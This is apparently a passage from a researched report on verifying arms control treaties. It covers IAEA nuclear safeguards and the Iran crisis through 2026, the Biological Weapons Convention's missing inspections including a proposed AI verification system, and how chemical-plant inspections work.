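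The plant's operator measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves the plant, and the stock on hand at each inventory. The government reports these figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Inspectors check them by counting items, weighing containers, taking radiation readings and sending samples to a laboratory. They visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. Separated plutonium could become a weapon within weeks, so the agency wants to detect a theft within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, it allows about a year.

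Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. An inspector who has measured a container can seal it, and doesn't need to measure it again if the seal is intact on the next visit. Cameras record storage rooms and the routes by which material could leave. If a seal is broken or the recording has a gap, inspectors have to measure everything again, although neither proves theft. Inspectors call an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it is very hard to restore once lost.

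If inspectors cannot get into a site, or find a discrepancy that the government cannot explain, the agency's director general reports this to its 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can demand cooperation or find the state in non-compliance. If it finds non-compliance, the agency's statute requires it to report this to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) points out. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and its five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946.

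### What the accounts can show

Material accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. At the end of each period, inspectors calculate:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 560 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg according to its records, so 40 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes or lost in waste, or the discrepancy may come from measurement error.

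The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure allows for manufacturing losses, but some critics think it is too high because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan planned for its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, shows the limits of the method. A measurement error of 1% would make the annual balance uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A loss of 40 kg, enough for five bombs, would be well within that error.

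A theft must be even larger to be detected reliably. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, inspectors who want a false alarm in no more than one in twenty years without theft must ignore gaps below about 130 kg (1.645 × 80). They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 260 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

Taking stock more often helps. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. A sudden large theft would stand out, but a slow one might not, because errors accumulate over the year. If each month's error were independent, the total uncertainty after twelve months would be about 23 kg (6.7 × √12). But if a scale reads slightly wrong in the same direction every month, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

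This is why inspectors also need seals and cameras, and need to know the building well. The problem is far smaller at an ordinary power reactor, where plutonium sits inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. It is worst at plants that handle material as liquid, powder or gas, including the reprocessing and enrichment plants that the 1946 consultants wanted to put under international ownership.

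### The Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounts cover only the material a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme while its declared material passed inspection. North Korea had also hidden some of its activities. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help inspectors look for what a state has not declared.

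A state that adopts the Additional Protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It also reports on related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Inspectors can ask to visit places that the state has not declared as nuclear facilities, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Rules called managed access let the state protect secrets at a site that are unrelated to the treaty. The protocol makes a hidden plant more likely to leave some inconsistency that inspectors can notice, though they still need a reason to look in the right place.

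The protocol is voluntary. Some 144 states have negotiated one, according to a September 2026 letter to the US Congress from more than two dozen nonproliferation experts, in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back and Looking Ahead* (2026). The experts opposed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require the protocol. The deal could eventually give the Saudis American enrichment technology, which the United States has never provided to a country without nuclear weapons. A separate safeguards agreement would widen inspectors' access only at sites involved in American cooperation on nuclear fuel. It would not cover the uranium exploration Saudi Arabia has already done with a Chinese company.

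The experts are campaigning against the deal, but their concern about precedent is reasonable. Countries accept the protocol partly because suppliers ask for it, so they have less reason to accept it if the United States stops asking.

### Osirak and North Korea

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on the reactor, and inspectors had found no violation. Israel's government thought that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs anyway. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

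The Israeli raid removed one possible source of plutonium, but that source was the part of Iraq's programme that outsiders could most easily watch. As long as Iraq let them stay, French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it difficult to produce much plutonium there in secret. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into enriching uranium at sites that inspectors did not know about.

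Inspectors in North Korea found signs of undeclared plutonium, but governments failed to make use of the warning. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Their samples indicated that it had done so several times and might therefore have hidden some of the plutonium. In early 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty, which any member may do with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

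North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

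American officials considered bombing the plutonium plants in 1994, but a war would have endangered the millions of South Koreans living within range of North Korean guns. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test and tightened them for more than a decade, but North Korea did not disarm. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

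### Iran: from the first referral to the 2015 agreement

*Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*, by Kimball, Davenport and Countryman, recounts that Iran's first enrichment work was secret and formed part of an organised weapons effort before 2003. All three are from the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours a negotiated settlement. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. In 2005 it offered to limit itself to 164 centrifuges, a single linked group, or cascade. The United States wanted no enrichment at all and rejected the offer, and by May 2025 Iran had 125 cascades.

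The NPT gives members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment. Iran thinks the right includes enrichment, and the United States disagrees. Iran also had some reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it invested $1 billion in a French-based enrichment plant that was supposed to give it a tenth of the output, but it never received any enriched uranium.

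The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. The sanctions hurt Iran, but Kimball and colleagues also give much of the credit for the later agreement to President Obama's willingness to let Iran continue some enrichment.

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235, which is enough for power stations, and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. Inspectors could also monitor its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. In return, other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The limits extended Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from a few months to about a year. Critics objected that some limits would expire and that the agreement did not settle questions about Iran's earlier nuclear work. Albright, Burkhard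 and Stricker (2025) note in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA's investigation of Iran's secret activities stopped from 2015 to 2018. A major new investigation began in 2019.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and soon afterwards began enriching uranium to 60%. Kimball and colleagues estimate that by late May 2025 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for eight to ten within weeks.

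Kimball and colleagues think this history explains why Iran would not give up enrichment entirely. The United States could restore sanctions quickly if it left another agreement, while Iran would need much longer to rebuild its plants. The Americans and Soviets had a similar argument in 1946 about who would be worse off if a deal collapsed.

### The strikes of 2025 and the fighting of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully since 2019 with the investigation into undeclared material and activities. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly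 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three sites on 22 June.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it further to make a typical weapon. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the enriched uranium. The inspectors left the country by the end of the month for their own safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

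Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections might resume. Later that month, the UN sanctions that had been lifted under the 2015 agreement came back into force. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. By February 2026 the agency was relying on commercial satellite images. These showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

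The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American-Iranian talks attended by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran was to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By 23 November the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported.

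Inspectors now see very little in Iran. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

| | Just before the strikes of June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power station | Inspected | Inspected |
| Three enrichment plants then operating | Inspected | Destroyed or badly damaged; no access |
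| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June; never inspected | Exact location and contents unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, nearly all verified | Amount and location unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| Undeclared sites | No Additional Protocol access since February 2021 | No Additional Protocol access |

Iran blames the attacks for all this. Its foreign ministry called the charge of non-compliance a result of American and Israeli aggression, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran is right that the attacks disrupted inspections at the bombed sites, since inspectors were working there until the day the bombing started. But the Board made its non-compliance finding the day before the bombing, and it concerned conduct going back to 2019. Damage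 also cannot explain why Iran keeps inspectors out of sites that were not bombed. The IAEA counted 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not affected, but according to its June 2026 report, it had been able to inspect only Bushehr.

The Board was slow to use its powers. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for 15 months, to give Iran time to change course, then on 9 September 2026 voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report it. Russia and China voted against. Since either can veto new measures in the Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the Council was unlikely to act.

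Kimball and colleagues warned in June 2025 that bombing might delay Iran but would make its programme harder to monitor. They were right about monitoring. They also thought Iran's leaders would become more likely to announce withdrawal from the NPT, but by September 2026 Iran was still a member and its president was offering inspections as part of a wider deal. The bombing seriously damaged Iran's known ability to enrich uranium. Whether it left Iran further from a bomb depends on the missing uranium and any surviving centrifuges, which inspectors can no longer check.

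### Did safeguards slow the spread of the bomb?

President Kennedy feared a world of perhaps 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are nine, and Weiler counted this lower number as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's main success. The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was worried about how many countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those countries turned out not to want one. The countries most determined to have nuclear weapons could also stay out of the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so a low rate of cheating among members may partly reflect who chose to join.

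Alliances are also a large part of why more countries do not have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards one in the 1970s and backed down under pressure from the United States, which they needed for their defence. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the NPT, so the treaty can hardly have compelled it to do so.

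Yet American alliances did not always help to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the United States considered a joint NATO nuclear force that would have given West Germany a share in controlling such weapons. Weiler recalled that the State Department's European section opposed work on the NPT because it would antagonise the allies. President Johnson dropped the joint force, which helped make the treaty possible. Under the treaty, international inspectors would also check West Germany's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, an assurance that an American alliance could not give the Soviet Union.

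The best evidence for safeguards comes from Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which joined the NPT and sought a bomb anyway. Only North Korea succeeded, after leaving the treaty. Safeguards alone did not stop the other two. War ended Iraq's programme, and Libya gave up its own in 2003 after years of sanctions and a secret negotiation. But all three had to hide much of their work, which made it slower and more expensive, and inspectors found evidence of North Korea's deception 14 years before its first test.

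Safeguards probably did less than alliances to determine which countries wanted a bomb, and more to reassure their neighbours. That reassurance is now missing around Iran, because no one can tell its neighbours where its uranium is. The experts who wrote to Congress about the Saudi deal noted that senior Saudi officials, including the crown prince, have threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapons capability, which the Saudis must for now judge without that information.

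## A ban without inspectors: biological weapons

Under the NPT, five countries may keep their bombs while inspectors check almost everyone else. Every member of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, agreed to give up biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly broke it on a huge scale for nearly twenty years. An attempt to add inspections collapsed in 2001, and governments are still arguing about whether to try again.

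### From the Geneva Protocol to Nixon

After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods" in war. They could still develop and stockpile both. Many countries, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the protocol was in practice a promise not to use these weapons first. Japan signed but did not ratify it, and the Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China during the 1930s and 1940s. The United States did not ratify it until 1975 and built a biological arsenal in the meantime.

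On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced that arsenal without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He limited American research to defensive work, such as vaccines, and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins.

The military case for giving up these weapons was fairly simple. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. Nixon spoke of their "potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep some capability, but Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird did not support them.

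Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, made a different argument, about proliferation. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could threaten the United States with mass killing. Biological weapons might let many more do it, and American research would show them how. Large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over a wide area, which made them more attractive to generals but also gave the United States more reason to keep other countries from wanting them.

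### What the treaty forbids

Talks on banning chemical and biological weapons together were making no progress, so in 1969 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Its draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union resisted a separate treaty until March 1971, then agreed with the United States on a text that left out those investigations. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It now has 189 members, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026).

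Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. They give up any weapon or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, and they may not help anyone else get these weapons. They had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Under Article X, they promise to share biological technology for peaceful ends.

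Lawyers call this way of defining a weapon the general purpose criterion, and the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention later used it too. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion extends the ban to germs not yet discovered. A list of forbidden germs would have gone out of date as soon as biologists learned to alter them.

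However, an outsider can rarely recognise a violation on sight, because drug companies also own fermenters large enough to grow tonnes of bacteria. Under the 1946 plan, an unauthorised uranium mine would have been enough to prove a violation.

This was one reason the treaty left out inspectors, as American and British officials doubted that inspections could reliably find a secret programme. The Soviet Union also refused to allow foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and did not think it needed them, so it lost little by signing a treaty it could not verify.

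A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the treaty gives no protection against cheating by those countries, which are the best able to cheat. In 2022 Russia became the first member to make a formal complaint to the Council, accusing the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty at laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

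### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around 1973, a year after signing the treaty, it expanded the work by setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made drugs and vaccines. The military paid for its secret work and set its goals. Biopreparat did make medicines, so the cover story was hard to disprove.

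*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Those at Vector, in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. Former officials said that a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in a war. The Soviets relied heavily on this spare capacity, which is harder to find than a stockpile.

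The Soviet Union's motive for violating the ban was partly scientific. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the Soviet leadership that the West was pulling ahead in genetics and that military money could close the gap. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but they had no good way to check without inspections.

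In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. In 1980 the United States asked for an explanation under the treaty, and the Soviet government again blamed meat. Western scientists disagreed about whom to believe, and Meselson thought for years that the Soviet account was plausible.

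He was able to check it in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The damage was mainly in the victims' chests, which suggested that they had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on Meselson's team, interviewed families to find out where the victims had lived and worked. The team plotted these places on a map and compared them with old weather records.

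Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published the result in *Science* in 1994. They identified 77 people who fell ill, at least 66 of whom died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cows had died in villages up to 50 km away. The strip lined up with the wind on Monday 2 April, so the spores had almost certainly escaped that day. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram, and possibly only a few milligrams.

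The study settled the question 15 years after the outbreak, and could do so only because the Soviet state no longer existed. By then Western governments had learned much more about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and he denied it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. In May of that year Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, told a newspaper that the military had caused it.

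### The inspections that stalled

American and British experts first visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a fuller system, known as the trilateral process. Each side could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military laboratories were to follow.

The experts inspected several Russian sites in 1993 and early 1994. David Kelly, a British member of the teams, later described evasion and obstruction by their hosts. The Russians then visited a British vaccine plant, a US government animal-disease laboratory and two sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer. One of the Pfizer sites was a wartime plant in Indiana, and the Russians argued that it showed the United States had kept the capacity to make weapons. American drug companies concluded that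 an inspection could leave even an innocent firm under suspicion.

The three governments never agreed on rules for the military visits, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Russia has not opened its main military biological laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), to Western inspectors. The US State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

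The trilateral visits suggest that biological inspection fails when the host can refuse to continue. They are often cited as proof that it does not work at all, but the experts who went in 1991 saw enough to be convinced that the Soviets were lying, even though their hosts had had time to prepare.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

Meanwhile the treaty's members were trying to add inspections to it. Government experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that none would be enough alone, though combinations could help. They also considered how inspections might affect research and industry, and a paper for the BWC Special Conference (1994) recommended that any further work take these effects into account. The conference set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which began work in 1995.

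The negotiations moved slowly. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. In a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the brackets enclosed the organisation that would receive countries' declarations, the deadline for sending them, and even the word "verification". A year later, the heading "Voluntary Visits" was still in brackets in another draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998).

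In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text of about 210 pages. Under it, countries would declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would visit some of these sites at random and ask about unclear declarations. It could also investigate a suspicious outbreak or building at a member's request.

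On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text of the protocol and said that further redrafting would not save it. He objected first that it would not catch cheats, because a government could do its illegal work at a small undeclared site, and almost anything inspectors found at a declared one would have an innocent explanation.

The protocol's supporters replied that it could be useful without catching every violator, because it would make a large programme riskier and give governments a legal way to ask awkward questions. They could also point to Iraq, where UN inspectors noticed in 1995 that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted making biological weapons. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections after a war and given the inspectors sweeping powers, and the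 protocol would not have given its inspectors comparable ones.

Mahley's second objection was that inspections would put company secrets at risk. A drug company may have spent years improving the microbe that makes its product, and an inspector could carry the microbe away on a swab. The conditions in which it grows best can be just as valuable. Supporters answered that the draft let the host decide how much visitors saw on a routine visit. Britain and other countries had held practice inspections and found that companies could protect their secrets. European countries also had large drug industries, and their governments supported the protocol.

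These two objections conflict, because letting the host cover equipment and refuse samples keeps company secrets fairly safe but also protects military ones. The United States had itself pushed for narrower declarations and less intrusive visits, and critics complained that it then rejected the result as too weak. Its doubts about how much the text would help detect were still reasonable, even though it was partly responsible for the weaknesses. The claim about company secrets was less convincing, because the chemical industry had already accepted international inspections.

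The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could make anthrax-like bacteria from commercially available equipment. They had also planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government called the projects defensive, which may well be true, but it would have had trouble explaining them to foreign inspectors. American officials also feared that some countries would use the protocol to weaken export controls.

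Several other countries wanted to continue without the United States but could not, because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, as Guthrie recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). That December the United States tried to end the group's mandate as well. The mandate still formally exists, but the group has not met since.

### A new round of talks

For the next two decades, members mostly exchanged information. They are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports, and many are incomplete or never submitted. Since 2006 the treaty has had a small support office, which started with three staff.

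In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate included verification, which members would formally discuss for the first time in 20 years, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023). The group again works by consensus. It was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but missed that date.

On verification, the BWC Working Group has provisionally agreed mainly to set up another working group. Under the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the new group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote inspections, and investigations of suspected violations. It would have to balance these measures against "confidential proprietary rights", the same problem as in 2001. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft would also increase the support office from four people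 to seven.

States have struggled to agree even on the new group's agenda. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to look only at the bans on having the weapons and the duty to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share technology. In August the United States also questioned the phrase "legally-binding", as Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A Dutch compromise, recorded in a United Nations transcript, would have the group discuss forbidden activities, the types and quantities of agents, and equipment. States have also long disagreed about export controls. Some want easier access to materials and know-how, while others insist on their right to refuse, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

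By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, but no part is final until the whole is. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

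### The American proposal to verify with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the proposal and suggested using AI to look for signs of dangerous or illegal work. In October the United States (2025) invited other countries to help build a set of such tools.

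Details have been scarce. In *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published in The Trench, Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes how American officials explained the idea at an event in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end, without connecting it to AI. The Americans submitted no working paper. Guthrie was slightly more positive, writing in CBW Events that much was unresolved but that DiNanno's presence showed high-level interest.

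AI could plausibly help find suspicious sites by comparing scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and official declarations. It could, for example, pick out an institute that buys large fermenters but sells no products. Someone would then have to visit the institute to find out what was in the fermenters, but the treaty gives nobody the right to do that, and the United States rejected a limited version of that right in 2001. An accused government would also want to know who built the system and what data it used. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, 2026) argues for systems that outsiders can audit and for leaving judgements about compliance to people.

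### Why the ban survived the cheating

The Soviet Union was the largest violator but not the only one. South Africa ran a small secret programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the treaty. Iraq had signed but not ratified the treaty when it filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins before the 1991 Gulf War. Even so, biological weapons did not spread as widely as many had feared, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit.

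Some of that credit belongs to the weapons' drawbacks. Nixon gave them up before the treaty, and most armed forces never wanted them much. But the treaty did change how governments behaved. Those that kept such weapons had to hide and lie about them, and no government today openly claims a right to have them.

A harsher view is that the ban made things worse, because a secret arsenal is more valuable when everyone else has disarmed. The timing of Biopreparat fits this view. But the Soviet programme was already decades old, and its leaders feared falling behind in genetics and believed the Americans still had weapons, so they might well have expanded it without a treaty. On either view, the treaty did very little to restrain the Soviet Union.

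The ban survived mainly because the other members could keep to it without endangering their security. The United States did not restart its own programme when it suspected the Soviets of cheating, or later when it knew, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had never thought biological weapons essential to its defence. If biological weapons had given the Soviet Union a decisive military advantage, the United States would have been under great pressure to build them again.

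## A ban that inspects private industry: chemical weapons

When the United States rejected biological inspections in 2001, partly to protect company secrets, international inspectors were already visiting American chemical plants. They did so under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members. IAEA inspectors had long visited privately owned nuclear plants, but there were few of those. The chemical treaty covers thousands of ordinary factories, nearly all of which have never made a weapon.

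### Which factories count

The general purpose criterion defines a weapon by its holder's purpose. This makes the ban very broad but does not help decide which factories to inspect. To guide inspections, the negotiators drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules, based on how dangerous each chemical is and how much industry needs it. They added a fourth group for plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

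| Group | Examples | Yearly amount a plant must declare | Yearly amount that opens it to inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Over 100 g, for medical and research laboratories | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients and toxic chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 49 |
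| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents, plastics ingredients and pesticides | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | 130 |

A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. The fourth group excludes plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

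The schedules determine who must file declarations and accept inspections. The ban also covers the use of unlisted chemicals as weapons, including chlorine, which armies have used this way since 1915.

### One inspection, from declaration to report

Suppose a company uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. Thiodiglycol can also be used to make mustard gas. The company reports the amount to a government office called the National Authority, which sends the country's declaration to the OPCW by the end of March. The OPCW can inspect the plant because it uses more than 10 tonnes a year.

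It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. A small team of inspectors arrives with government escorts, and the company has up to three hours to brief them on the plant and its safety rules. They can then stay for up to 96 hours. (Plants in Schedule 3 and the fourth group get five days' notice and a visit of about one day.)

The inspectors walk through the plant to see whether the equipment makes sense for an ink business, and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They also compare purchases, production records and stocks. If the company bought 40 tonnes, put 37 into ink and added 2 to its stock, it must account for the remaining tonne, which may have gone out with the waste. Because a chemical arsenal is bulky, inspectors can tolerate errors that would be alarming in a plutonium plant, but checks of this kind could not find the few milligrams an assassin needs.

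If the inspectors want a sample, the company's staff usually take it. The team can analyse it on site with a machine that separates the mixture and identifies its parts. The software can be set to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so inspectors can check a tank at an ink factory for mustard gas without learning the ink's recipe.

The team goes over its preliminary findings with its hosts within a day of finishing. It writes a final report within ten days, the government adds any comments, and the report reaches the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection. If a serious doubt remains, the director-general takes it to the Executive Council, which has 41 member governments.

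### Why the chemical industry agreed

Chemical companies had an image problem in the 1980s. Western firms had sold Iraq materials and equipment that it used to make poison gas, and the West German company Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. The company's head went to prison in 1990. Large companies did not want the public to associate them with the chemical weapons trade, and almost none of them made money from it.

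Chemical companies also expected more regulation with or without a treaty. Governments were already tightening export controls, and the companies preferred one set of international rules that they had helped to write. Industry representatives advised the negotiators throughout the 1980s, and in 1989 they publicly backed a ban at a conference in Canberra.

The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay out. During the US ratification debate, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. That was about 1% of US chemical exports, so it probably mattered less than reputation and predictable rules. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

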